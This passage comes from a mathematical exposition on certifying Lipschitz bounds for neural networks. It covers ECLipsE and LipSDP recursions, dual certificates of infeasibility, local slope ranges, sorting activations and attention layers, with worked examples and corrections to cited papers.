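If g_i is zero, any positive λ works. M_0 = I is positive definite, so by induction every layer has a suitable multiplier. This holds for any valid choice of earlier multipliers, so the recursion never has to backtrack. Some F > 0 always satisfies the final condition, because M_{l−1} is positive definite and F can be as small as necessary.

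Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the small programs in ECLipsE always have a feasible point. Setting λ = 2/g_i and c = 0.9/(g_i · ‖W_{i+1}‖²) satisfies the constraint at layer i with a margin of at least 0.1/g_i.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a shorter proof for one hidden layer, which eliminates that layer first and then makes L large enough. The conclusion is correct, but the printed multiplier doesn't work. In the notation used here it is λ = F·‖W_2‖², which makes the block λI − F·W_2ᵀW_2 singular. The proof then applies a pseudo-inverse without checking the range condition. For the network y = ReLU(x), this choice gives the matrix

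```
[  1     -F/2 ]
[ -F/2    0   ]
```

which is not semidefinite for any F > 0. Doubling the multiplier repairs the proof. The block is then at least F·‖W_2‖²·I, and eliminating it leaves a matrix no smaller than I − F·‖W_2‖²·W_1ᵀW_1. This is semidefinite whenever L is at least ‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖, so the repaired proof also recovers the norm-product bound.

### How the result compares with the norm-product bound

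The closed-form rule of ECLipsE-Fast sets λ_i = 2/g_i, in the middle of the permitted range. An eigenvalue μ of G_i then gives M_i the eigenvalue 2/g_i − μ/g_i². Since μ lies between 0 and g_i,

(1/g_i) · I ≤ M_i ≤ (2/g_i) · I,

where A ≤ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. Inverting M_i and multiplying by W_{i+1} on both sides gives

½ · ‖W_{i+1}‖² · g_i ≤ g_{i+1} ≤ ‖W_{i+1}‖² · g_i.

The chain starts at g_1 = ‖W_1‖² and ends at g_l, whose square root is the bound. If P is the norm-product bound, then

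P / 2^((l−1)/2) ≤ L ≤ P.

The upper limit is the guarantee from the previous section. The lower limit implies that each hidden layer can improve on the norm-product bound P by a factor of at most √2. Network A reaches the lower limit, since P is 2 and the rule proves L = √2.

The upper limit also holds for ECLipsE, because the closed-form choice is one of its candidates at each layer and it makes g_{i+1} at least as small as that choice would. ECLipsE is still not guaranteed to beat ECLipsE-Fast overall. On the earlier network with W_3 = (0, 1), ECLipsE can prove any bound from 1 to 2, depending on which of the tied multipliers it picks, while ECLipsE-Fast proves 1.67.

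### Why a valid bound can be useless

Improving on the norm-product bound doesn't guarantee a useful certificate, since even a much better bound may certify only a tiny radius. For a trained digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, the best of Syed and Hu's formulas gave L = 17.32. A margin of 2 then yields a certified radius of 0.082. A digit image has 784 pixels, and changing each by the same amount t is a Euclidean change of 28t. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a uniform change of up to 0.0029. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover changing every pixel by even one step.

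The network may really be that sensitive for some pair of inputs, possibly far from any realistic image, in which case no bound on the global constant can help. Or the proof may be loose. Two sources of looseness can be separated using the formal constant, which is the largest stretch the network could produce if each ReLU could be on or off independently of the others. It is at least the true constant, because it includes on/off combinations that no input produces, and at most the best LipSDP bound, because the slope conditions allow all these combinations. For network B, the true constant is 1, while the formal constant and the best LipSDP bound are both 2.

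*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) limits the second gap for two-layer networks when perturbations are measured by the largest change in any coordinate. It proves that its semidefinite program, GeoLIP, overestimates the formal constant by a factor of less than 1.783. The theorem doesn't limit the first gap, which depends on the biases. But on the two-layer networks in the paper's experiments, GeoLIP's bounds were also within that factor of lower bounds found by sampling inputs, so they were less than 1.783 times the true constant.

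### Greedy choices can refuse a provable bound

Suppose we want to prove the bound L = 1.2 for network A, whose true constant is 1. Then F = 1/1.44 ≈ 0.694, and the final condition requires λ − 2F and λ − λ²/2 to be positive.

| λ | λ − 2F | λ − λ²/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.389 | 0.5 | fails |
| 1.6 | 0.211 | 0.32 | passes |

Any λ between 1.389 and 2 passes. ECLipsE-Fast sets λ = 1, so a test based on it rejects a bound that is true and provable.

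ECLipsE finds a passing λ here because it takes the output matrix into account. With a second hidden layer, it can fail too. Network C extends network A with

```
W_2 = [ 1   1 ]      W_3 = ( 1  0 )
      [ 1  -1 ]
```

The first neuron of the second hidden layer computes ReLU(p + q) = |x|. The second neuron computes ReLU(p − q), which does not affect the output. The true Lipschitz constant is again 1.

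With a shared multiplier λ in the first hidden layer, G_2 is diagonal, with entries 2/λ and 2/(λ − λ²/2). ECLipsE minimizes the larger entry, which is the second. The unique best choice is λ = 1, even if the two neurons can have different multipliers, and it gives entries of 2 and 4. In the next layer, the entry of M_2 for the first neuron is then at most 1/2, which is less than F = 0.694, so the test of L = 1.2 fails for any multipliers in the second hidden layer.

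With λ = 1.6, the entries of G_2 are 1.25 and 6.25. The multipliers 1.6 and 0.32 in the second hidden layer make M_2 diagonal, with entries 0.8 and 0.16. Subtracting F from the first entry leaves 0.106, so every stage passes, which proves L = 1.2. The greedy choice failed because it favored a direction that doesn't affect the output.

The same thing happens in Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments. For their random network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, the norm-product bound is 49.696, and the four main methods have the following limits.

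| Prescribed L | ECLipsE-Fast (30.884) | LipSDP-Layer (30.763) | ECLipsE (18.974) | LipSDP-Neuron (18.851) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 30.8 | refused | proved | proved | proved |
| 25 | refused | refused | proved | proved |
| 18.9 | refused | refused | refused | proved |
| 18.5 | refused | refused | refused | refused |

The greedy choice in ECLipsE loosens the bound by only 0.65%, which Xu and Sivaranjani reasonably call minor, but even a small loss can change the result of a yes-or-no test. For example, ECLipsE fails to certify L = 18.9, although it is a valid bound. All four methods fail at L = 18.5, but the true Lipschitz constant could still be below 18.5.

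### Four verdicts

A test of a prescribed bound can support four different conclusions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The bound is certified | Multipliers that pass every stage | How far L is above the true constant |
| These multipliers failed | A vector that makes the joint form zero or negative | Whether other multipliers would pass |
| The joint condition is infeasible | A dual certificate | Whether the network satisfies the bound |
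| The network violates the bound | Two inputs, or a gradient, that exceed L | How large the true constant is |

If the network violates the bound, the joint condition is infeasible, because any solution would prove that the bound holds. If the joint condition is infeasible, the recursion fails for every choice of multipliers. However, the recursion can fail for one choice of multipliers even when the joint condition is feasible, and the joint condition can be infeasible even when the network satisfies the bound.

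Software can easily blur these distinctions. The search algorithm in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* avoids this by returning either "certified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result does not imply infeasibility, because the algorithm searches only some of the possible solutions. Running out of time or memory also counts as "unknown".

### What a failed stage shows

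When a stage matrix is not positive definite, some nonzero vector makes its quadratic form zero or negative. Setting the changes at the eliminated layers to their worst case extends this vector to the whole network without changing the form's value. The remainder is therefore not positive for these changes, so these multipliers fail the strict joint condition.

For network A with λ = 1 and L = 1.2, one such vector is Δx = 0, Δp = 1, Δq = 1, where the remainder is −0.778. No two inputs can produce these changes, because the hidden neurons cannot change while the input stays the same, so the vector does not show that the network violates the bound. For any λ, the remainder at this vector is 2λ − 4F, which is negative when λ is below 2F = 1.389. The vector therefore rules out all such values, but it does not rule out λ = 1.6.

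The recursion can fail at a different stage from the one with the bad multiplier. In network C, the greedy test failed at the output, but only a change in the first hidden layer could repair it. Where the recursion fails also depends on the direction of elimination. When elimination starts from the output, network A with λ = 1 fails at the first matrix instead of the last.

### Proving that no multipliers work

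One vector may rule out some multipliers and a second vector others. A dual certificate is a collection of vectors that together rule out all of them. Each vector lists hypothetical changes at the input and all hidden layers, and the collection must satisfy two conditions:

- For every neuron, the total of Δz·(Δv − Δz) over the collection is at least zero.
- The total of ‖Δx‖² − F·‖Δy‖² over the collection is negative.

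The remainder is the second expression minus a sum of the slope expressions weighted by nonnegative multipliers. Its total over the collection is therefore negative for every choice of multipliers. If the joint matrix were semidefinite, the remainder would be at least zero for each vector, and so would the total. Hence no multipliers make the joint matrix semidefinite.

The single vector (Δx, Δp, Δq) = (1, 1, 0) refutes L = 0.9 for network A, where F = 1.235. It makes both slope expressions zero and the Lipschitz expression 1 − 1.235 = −0.235. These changes occur between the inputs 0 and 1, so the network also violates the bound. For network B, the vector (1, 1, −1) refutes every L below 2 in the same way, although no two inputs produce it.

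A dual certificate refutes only the condition for which it was computed. In the earlier network, where W_1 doubles the first coordinate and W_2 the second, the best bound was 2.5 with one shared multiplier and 2 with separate multipliers. For the changes Δx = (0.8, 0.4) and Δz = (1, 1), the slope expressions are 0.6 and −0.6, which add up to zero, and the Lipschitz expression is 0.8 − 5F, which is negative for every L below 2.5. With a shared multiplier only the sum of the slope expressions matters, so the vector (Δx, Δz) refutes L = 2.2. With separate multipliers each neuron's slope expression must be nonnegative, and the second is not, so the same vector does not refute any value of L. Likewise, in the table for the network with 50 layers, if L = 25 were refuted for LipSDP-Layer, it could still be provable with LipSDP-Neuron.

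Some dual certificates need no semidefinite solver. Choose a slope between 0 and 1 for every neuron in layer i, put the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix S_i, and compute

‖W_l · S_{l−1} · W_{l−1} · … · S_1 · W_1‖.

If fixing each activation's slope at an allowed value gives a linear network whose Lipschitz constant exceeds L, no multipliers can prove the bound L, because the certificate would also have to cover that linear network. With slope 1 everywhere, this check takes one pass of matrix products. It can miss some infeasible conditions, since some can be refuted only by several vectors together.

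A dual certificate does not always exist when no multipliers work. MOSEK's *Duality in conic optimization* gives the relevant theorem of alternatives for semidefinite programs, known as the conic form of Farkas' lemma. It states that exactly one of three things is true: the problem has a solution, a dual certificate exists, or the problem has no solution but comes arbitrarily close to having one. In the proof, everything the constraints can produce forms a convex cone, and the target belongs to the cone, lies on its boundary without belonging to it, or lies strictly outside. If the target is strictly outside, a hyperplane separates it from the cone, and that hyperplane is the certificate.

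The borderline case never arises for ordinary linear inequalities. *An exact duality theory for semidefinite programming based on sums of squares* (Klep and Schweighofer, 2012) explains that simple certificates of this kind exist only for "strongly infeasible" LMIs. It constructs a more complicated, nonlinear certificate that covers every infeasible LMI.

MOSEK calls borderline problems ill-posed and says that they should not appear in practice. In this field a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero can create one. Add such a neuron to y = ReLU(x), giving W_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ and W_2 = (1, 1). If its multiplier is μ, the non-strict joint condition requires

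(λ − λ²/4 − F) · (μ − F) ≥ F²,

with both factors positive. Every L above 1 is provable with a large enough μ. At L = 1, the first factor is at most zero, so no multipliers work, but by raising μ we can come as close as we like. Deleting the dead neuron removes the problem, and so does a slightly larger L.

For the strict condition used by the recursion, either suitable multipliers exist or there is a collection of vectors, not all zero, for which the slope totals are nonnegative and the Lipschitz total is zero or negative. In the example with the dead neuron, Δx = 1, Δp = 1 and Δq = 0 give a Lipschitz total of exactly zero at L = 1. The strict condition therefore fails at L = 1, even though the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound holds.

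### Proving that the network violates the bound

Showing that the network itself violates the Lipschitz bound L requires inputs that it can actually receive. Two such inputs are enough if their outputs differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs, and anyone can check this by running the network on both.

A gradient can serve the same purpose. Around almost every input, a ReLU network is linear, with a matrix J of partial derivatives. If ‖J‖ exceeds L, the input forms a violating pair with any point a small enough step away in the direction that J stretches most. The input must not lie exactly where a ReLU switches on or off. At x = 0, a program that sets both ReLU slopes to 1 would compute a gradient of 2 for network B, although the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.

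*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* handles these switching points correctly with generalised Jacobians, which are built from the gradients at nearby inputs. Its search finds the largest norm of these Jacobians over a region. If that norm exceeds L, the network violates the bound. Otherwise, the bound holds within the region but may fail outside it. The search can be slow, and a linear-programming relaxation is faster but less accurate. As with attacks, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove the bound unless it is exhaustive.

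Sometimes the dual solution contains the worst input. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far the output of a network with one hidden layer can move when the input stays within a given distance of one point. Its vectors include the constant 1, so the biases remain in the calculation. It describes each ReLU by three facts that together define it: the output is nonnegative, it is at least as large as the input, and its product with the difference between the two is zero.

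If the optimal dual solution is a single vector, that vector satisfies all three facts for every neuron, so it describes a real run of the network. The bound is then exact, and the vector contains the input that moves the output furthest. If the solution has several vectors, the test doesn't tell us whether the bound is exact. A single vector in the dual of LipSDP proves less, because it only has to satisfy the slope conditions, as we saw with network B.

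These programs become too large when the network has hundreds of neurons. Ebihara and colleagues therefore first replace the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the chosen input, and demonstrate this on an MNIST classifier.

### What to do after a failure

Computing the product of weights and slopes is a sensible first step because it is quick and can rule out the joint condition. If the slopes come from the on-off pattern at an actual input, the product is the network's gradient there. A value above L then proves that the network violates the bound, so no method can certify it.

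If L is still possible, revising earlier multipliers may be enough. Recall the matrices N_i, obtained by eliminating layers from the output side, and write R_i = Λ_i − N_i for the part of N_i that comes from later layers. Suppose the stage matrices before layer i and the matrices N after it are all positive definite. The joint condition then reduces to

M_i − R_i being positive definite.

ECLipsE had to use c·W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} in place of R_i because it hadn't yet chosen the later multipliers. After a complete pass, R_i is known, so we can return to layer i, keep all other multipliers fixed, and choose Λ_i to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of M_i − R_i. This is again a small semidefinite program. Since the matrices N must be positive definite, we start from an L that the current multipliers can certify and tighten it from there.

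In network C, the greedy choice λ = 1 proved only L = 1.414. At that L, if the second hidden layer uses the multipliers 1 and 1/2, M_1 − R_1 has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). Raising λ to 1.22 makes both eigenvalues about 0.22. Recomputing the second hidden layer's multipliers then lowers the bound to 1.278. A second round raises λ to 1.41 and lowers the bound to 1.193, which proves the prescribed L = 1.2 that the greedy test failed to prove. No round can make the bound worse, but changing one layer at a time can stall before reaching the joint optimum.

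*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses a related strategy for networks that control physical systems. If a test fails, its algorithm fixes most of the unknowns, improves the others, and repeats for up to ten rounds. One of the two updates cannot make the result worse, but the other, which reruns a fast method such as ECLipsE, might. On a spacecraft-docking example, the bound on how strongly disturbances affect the spacecraft's motion fell from 1.96 to 1.38 with ECLipsE, while solving the full problem gave 1.15. Part of the improvement came from describing the network by more than a single Lipschitz constant.

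For small enough networks, solving for all layers together shows whether the joint condition can be satisfied, except in borderline cases or when numerical problems arise. The solver returns either multipliers that satisfy the condition or a dual certificate that none exist.

Relaxing L is often the simplest remedy. For the network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, accepting ECLipsE's bound of 18.974 instead of the prescribed 18.9 reduces every certified radius by 0.4%, which rarely matters. If the required L is far below what the joint condition can prove and no violation has been found, the proof needs more information about the network, such as its biases or the range of its inputs, because better multipliers won't help.

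## Other activation functions and limited input regions

The joint condition assumes only that each activation's slope lies between 0 and 1. Some activation functions have a narrower range of slopes, and others, such as GELU, have slopes outside these limits. Over a small region of inputs, a neuron may also use only part of its activation's range. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026) extends the recursion to all of these cases.

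### When the lower slope is not zero

Suppose that every chord of an activation function has a slope between α and β. The change in a neuron's output then lies between α·Δv and β·Δv, which is to say

(Δz − α·Δv) · (β·Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

With α = 0 and β = 1 this is the earlier condition. Otherwise, multiplying out gives a new term, −αβ·Δv². Since Δv_i = W_i·Δz_{i−1}, subtracting the conditions of layer i now adds

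W_iᵀ D_α Λ_i D_β W_i

to the diagonal block of layer i − 1, where the diagonal matrices D_α and D_β hold the slope bounds of layer i. The blocks beside the diagonal become −½W_iᵀ(D_α + D_β)Λ_i.

The joint matrix is still block tridiagonal, so we can eliminate layers as before. But the block to invert at layer i − 1 now depends on the multipliers of layer i as well. Call this block K_{i−1}. Starting from M_0 = I, the recursion is

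K_{i−1} = M_{i−1} + W_iᵀ D_α Λ_i D_β W_i,

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i (D_α + D_β) W_i K_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ (D_α + D_β) Λ_i.

The joint matrix is positive definite exactly when K_0 to K_{l−2} and M_{l−1} − F·W_lᵀW_l all are. (The paper's list starts at K_1. That is harmless unless some neuron has slope bounds of opposite signs, because K_0 is otherwise at least I.)

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small γ instead of replacing them with zero, so its slopes lie between γ and 1. The recursion uses the product of these bounds, p = γ, and their average, m = (1 + γ)/2. The paper misprints p as (γ + 1)/2 and m as (1 + γ²)/2.

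The original recursion already gives a valid bound for leaky ReLU, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, but the new recursion can give a tighter one. With γ = 1/2, network A computes ½|x| instead of |x|. The original recursion can't prove any L below 1 for this network, while the new one, with both multipliers close to 8, proves every L above 1/2, the network's exact Lipschitz constant. For the more common γ = 0.01, the bound improves by only 1%.

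### The small program and its feasibility

When ECLipsE-Gen reaches layer i, it knows M_{i−1} but not yet K_{i−1}, which contains the unknown Λ_i. It deals with this by leaving K_{i−1} in the matrix, as a block that is affine in Λ_i. The small program looks for the Λ_i that allows the largest c for which

```
[ K_{i-1}                       -1/2 W_iᵀ (D_α + D_β) Λ_i  ]
[ -1/2 Λ_i (D_α + D_β) W_i       Λ_i - c W_{i+1}ᵀ W_{i+1}  ]
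```

is positive definite. The solution determines K_{i−1} and M_i together. The choice is still greedy, and it also ignores the term that layer i + 1 will later add to M_i.

Of the three variants, Acc solves this program with one multiplier per neuron, Fast solves it with one per layer, and CF uses a closed formula.

The feasibility theorem in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* assumes that no neuron has slope bounds of opposite signs. Xu and Sivaranjani call this condition very mild, but two popular activation functions, GELU and SiLU, violate it. GELU's slopes range from about −0.129 to 1.129, and SiLU's range from about −0.1 to 1.1. The paper lists SiLU among the functions that the older method couldn't handle.

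A feasible multiplier exists even without the assumption. If M_{i−1} is positive definite, we can give every neuron in layer i the same multiplier ε. The extra term in K_{i−1} is proportional to ε, so K_{i−1} stays positive definite for small enough ε, even if that term is negative. M_i equals ε·I minus a term of order ε², so it is also positive definite for small ε. A small positive c then satisfies the program, so the basic feasibility proof also works for GELU and SiLU.

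The assumption serves two narrower purposes. It guarantees that K_{i−1} is at least M_{i−1}, which lets the paper's proof use a multiplier of a specific size. It also makes CF's closed formula possible. That formula first widens each slope range until one end is zero, for example from [0.3, 0.8] to [0, 0.8]. A range with zero in its interior can't be widened this way.

A different formula works if all neurons in a layer share the same bounds and β exceeds |α|. With g_i again the largest eigenvalue of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ, the smallest eigenvalue of M_i under a shared multiplier λ is

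λ − λ²(α + β)²g_i / (4 + 4λαβg_i).

It is largest at λ = 2/(g_i·β·(β − α)), where it equals 1/(β²g_i). For a single GELU neuron with weight 1, this gives λ = 1.41 and L = 1.129, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. For slopes from 0 to 1, this choice of λ reduces to the rule of ECLipsE-Fast.

### Certifying a ball of inputs

A certificate for one image needs to cover only a ball around it. Within a small ball, many neurons use only part of their activation's slope range, and a ReLU neuron may stay on or off throughout. For a ball of radius r around an input x_c, the local procedure works as follows:

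1. Run the network on x_c and record the number that enters each neuron's activation.
2. At layer i, take the diagonal of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ. The square root of entry j bounds the Lipschitz constant of neuron j's input.
3. Multiply this bound by r. Over the ball, the neuron's input stays within that distance of its recorded value.
4. Set α and β to the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function on this interval.
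5. Choose Λ_i with these slopes, compute M_i, and go on to the next layer.

The argument is not circular, because each layer uses only slope ranges already proved for the layers before it. The first layer needs no slopes, since M_0 = I and step 2 gives the length of each row of W_1. For each later layer, if the earlier ranges hold, any two inputs in the ball satisfy Δz_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}Δz_{i−1} ≤ ‖Δx‖², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound in step 2.

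The general rule is a safer basis for implementing step 4 than the paper's formulas for particular functions, because the tanh and ELU formulas are wrong. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 1, the printed formula gives a largest slope of 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1, so a certificate based on the formula could be false. The ELU formula gives all negative inputs the same slope. With ELU's usual parameter of 1, this would make every layer linear, and all three variants would return the same bound. The reported bounds differ between variants, so the code evidently uses another rule.

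Consider y = ReLU(x) for inputs within 1 of x_c = 3. The neuron's input stays between 2 and 4, so α = β = 1 and the slope condition becomes

−(Δz − Δx)² ≥ 0,

which forces Δz = Δx. The recursion gives K_0 = 1 + λ and M_1 = λ − λ²/(1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ), so it proves any L with L² > 1 + 1/λ. The limit is 1.22 for λ = 2 and 1.005 for λ = 100, and it reaches 1 only as λ goes to infinity.

A solver would therefore keep increasing λ until it ran into numerical problems. Xu and Sivaranjani leave neurons with a single possible slope out of the small program and afterwards give them a large but finite multiplier. In their experiments with Acc, this multiplier was 100 times the average of the other multipliers. If every neuron in a layer has a single possible slope, the layer is linear over the ball, and they merge its weights with those of the next layer.

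This neuron has a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere, so restricting the inputs to a smaller region doesn't improve the bound. For Network B, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the restriction does improve on the global bound of 2. Over the same ball, the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. With both multipliers set to 100, the recursion proves any L above 1.01. The local bound depends on the biases through the values recorded in step 1, while the global condition ignores them. For a ball around 0, however, both neurons can switch between slopes 0 and 1, and the bound is still 2.

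A local bound holds only for inputs inside its ball. If L is valid within radius r and the margin is m, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/(√2·L). A bound for a large ball also holds for every smaller ball inside it, so we can try several radii and keep the best certificate.

### Whether narrower ranges always help

For the joint condition with one multiplier per neuron, narrowing a slope range can't worsen the best bound. The paper states this correctly, but its proof keeps the multipliers fixed, and the claim can fail under that restriction. For one neuron with weight 1 and multiplier λ = 2, slopes from 0 to 1 give F = 1 and a bound of 1, but slopes from 1/2 to 1 give F = 0.875 and a bound of 1.07.

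Scaling the multiplier by the old width of the range divided by the new width repairs the proof. For every Δv and Δz, including impossible pairs, the new multiplier times the new slope expression is then at most the old multiplier times the old expression. The remainder therefore does not decrease, so any L proved before remains provable. In the example, the factor is 2, and λ = 4 gives F = 1 again. If the new range is a single slope, the factor is infinite, but large finite multipliers give bounds as close to the old one as we like.

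This repair needs a separate multiplier for each neuron. Let W_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and W_2 = (1, −1), and suppose both neurons share one multiplier. The best bound is 1 when both have slopes from 0 to 1. Narrowing the second neuron's slope range to [0, 1/2] raises the best bound to 1.04. With separate multipliers of 2 and 4, the bound is 1 again.

Choosing multipliers greedily can also give a looser bound when the slope ranges are narrower, because the multipliers chosen at one layer may suit later layers less well. In the paper's tests, Acc with local slope ranges gave a looser bound than the older, global ECLipsE on three of 20 small ReLU networks. On one of the three, with 15 layers of 10 neurons, Acc's bound was 35.0 and ECLipsE's was 28.3. The global bound also holds inside the ball, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

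### How tight the local bounds are

Those 20 networks had 5 to 25 layers, five inputs and two outputs, and the ball had radius 1. Acc's local bound was tighter than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound on only nine, sometimes by a factor of over 1,000. On the other 11, the greedy choice loosened the bound more than the smaller region tightened it. The greedy choice is evidently much less reliable than it appeared in the 2024 tests, where ECLipsE's global bound was about 1% looser than LipSDP-Neuron's. On these networks it was up to nine times as large.

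Results were similarly divided on 20 larger ELU networks, with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. Acc's bound was below 0.01 on 12 of them and between 55 and about 37,000 on the other eight. LipSDP-Neuron was also run on these networks, split into pieces of ten layers. With 100 neurons per layer, it gave bounds of 443 at 40 layers and 5,743 at 60, while Acc gave 0.00005 and 6,496.

Another experiment shrank the ball around a fixed centre, using leaky ReLU networks with γ = 0.01 and 128 neurons per layer. The norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) at the centre is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Its value was 0.235 for the 5-layer network and 0.00154 for the 30-layer network.

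| Radius | 5 layers, Acc | 5 layers, CF | 30 layers, Acc | 30 layers, CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 1,804,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 | 938,200 | 18,110,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 | 84,710 | 11,970,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 | 0.00903 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 | 0.00211 | 2,672,000 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00221 | 1,296,000 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00154 | 600,800 |

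At the smallest radius, Acc's bound matches the Jacobian norm to the printed precision on both networks. We would expect this once every neuron has a single slope, because the network is then linear over the ball. The sudden drop at 30 layers probably occurs because narrower ranges in early layers tighten the bounds on later inputs, which in turn narrows the later ranges. CF misses most of this gain because it replaces every positive lower slope with zero.

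According to the text, all the bounds fall steadily as the radius shrinks, but in the 30-layer network Acc's bound rises slightly as the radius goes from 1/125 to 1/625. The bound for radius 1/125, 0.00211, is also valid for the smaller ball.

The last experiment used Fast to compute local bounds for 20 test images on two MNIST classifiers. Each classifier had three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, and one was trained with a penalty on its Jacobian to make it more robust. As the radius shrank from 1/2 to 1/256, the bounds fell from 78.7 to between 14.6 and 21.1 for the ordinary network, and from 60.0 to between 5.5 and 9.7 for the robust one.

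For the robust network, the mean certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times what the norm-product bound of 236 gives. With balls of radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for every image, so it was in effect global. This bound accounts for most of the improvement, making the certified radius 3.9 times larger. Choosing smaller balls added a further factor of about 1.6.

Even so, the certificate is weak in absolute terms. A radius of 0.0122 corresponds to changing every pixel by about a ninth of one brightness step. When the attack radius increased from 1/256 to 1/2, about 40 times the certified radius, the network's failure rate rose only from 1.87% to 4.25%. The attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, but the network is probably considerably more robust than the certificates guarantee.

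### Activations that sort

GroupSort divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants favor these functions because sorting only rearranges values, so gradients keep their length as they pass through the activation.

The slope condition fails for activations such as MaxMin because each output depends on the whole group of inputs. If MaxMin's first input rises from 0 to 3 while the second stays at 1, the outputs go from (1, 0) to (3, 1), so the second output changes even though the second input does not.

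MaxMin can be rewritten using ReLU and a direct connection from the input, but LipSDP then proves only L = √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1. This form uses ReLU(v_1 − v_2) and ReLU(v_2 − v_1). As in network B, the slope conditions allow both ReLUs to be on at once. Both outputs would then equal v_1, so a change of 1 in v_1 would move the output by √2.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, replaced the slope condition with two facts about sorting. It never moves two vectors further apart, and it preserves the sum of each group. For each layer these give

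Δv_iᵀ T_i Δv_i − Δz_iᵀ T_i Δz_i ≥ 0,

where the block of T_i for each group is λI plus a multiple of the matrix of ones. The multiplier λ must be nonnegative, but the second multiple can have either sign because it multiplies an equation. A similar construction covers Householder activations, which leave a vector alone on one side of a plane and reflect it on the other.

The authors also derived terms that link Δv_i and Δz_i, but in their tests leaving them out gave the same bounds. Without these terms, the joint matrix has no blocks beside the diagonal, so we don't need Schur complements. The condition falls apart into

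I − W_1ᵀT_1W_1 ≥ 0, T_i − W_{i+1}ᵀT_{i+1}W_{i+1} ≥ 0, and T_{l−1} − F·W_lᵀW_l ≥ 0,

where the middle condition applies to each i from 1 to l − 2. Neighbouring conditions still share a T_i, so choosing the multipliers remains a joint problem. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer also cover GroupSort layers in their layer-by-layer formulation.

The table shows bounds for MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The lower bound is the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random inputs.

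| Network | Lower bound | New conditions | ReLU rewriting | Norm-product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 32 neurons | 34.64 | 38.55 | 40.28 | 42.46 |
| 8 layers, 64 neurons | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 128 neurons | 536.04 | 24,271 | no result | 74,167 |

The rewriting is so loose that at eight layers it gives a worse bound than the norm product. The new conditions improve on the norm-product bound in every row, but at 18 layers the bound they prove is still 45 times the largest gradient found.

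### Attention

Attention layers in transformers combine information from different tokens, such as pieces of text or image patches. For each token, the layer computes a score for every token, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. Each score is the inner product of two vectors that both depend on the input. When the input changes, the effect on a score depends on the original input as well as on the change, so no fixed weight matrix can describe that effect.

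Luo and colleagues explain that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are two tokens, the single numbers 0 and B, and all weights are 1. The first token's output is B/2, and a small change t in that token changes the output by about (1/2 + B²/4)·t. The factor is 25.5 for B = 10 and grows without limit as B increases. No F > 0 can therefore work globally, so any certificate must restrict the inputs.

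*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean norm. With two tokens, the Jacobian of softmax has norm 1/2 when both weights are 1/2, but only about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) use this dependence on the weights to derive a tighter local bound for the whole attention layer.

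Much like the local procedure for neurons, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) starts with a range for each score and finds the range of each attention weight from two extreme cases. A token's weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all others are at the bottom of theirs, and smallest in the opposite case. If one of 100 tokens has a score at least 10 higher than every other token's, the other 99 together get less than 0.5% of the weight.

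Another approach is to control the size of the vectors. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) divides the attention scores by the number of coordinates in the query vectors and proves that, in the norm it uses, attention is then 1-Lipschitz for inputs of unit norm. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer by multiplying and adding the constants of successive parts. This passes only one number from layer to layer, so it loses the directional information that a stage matrix would preserve.

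## Residual, convolutional and feedback structures

The recursion so far handles networks in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The quadratic form then has no terms linking non-adjacent layers, so eliminating a layer changes only the diagonal block of the next one. Residual networks lack this structure because they add a layer's input to a later output. Networks that control a physical system also lack it, because their output returns to their input through that system. Convolutional networks have this structure, but their layers are so large that the stage matrices become unmanageable.

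### How a corner block spreads

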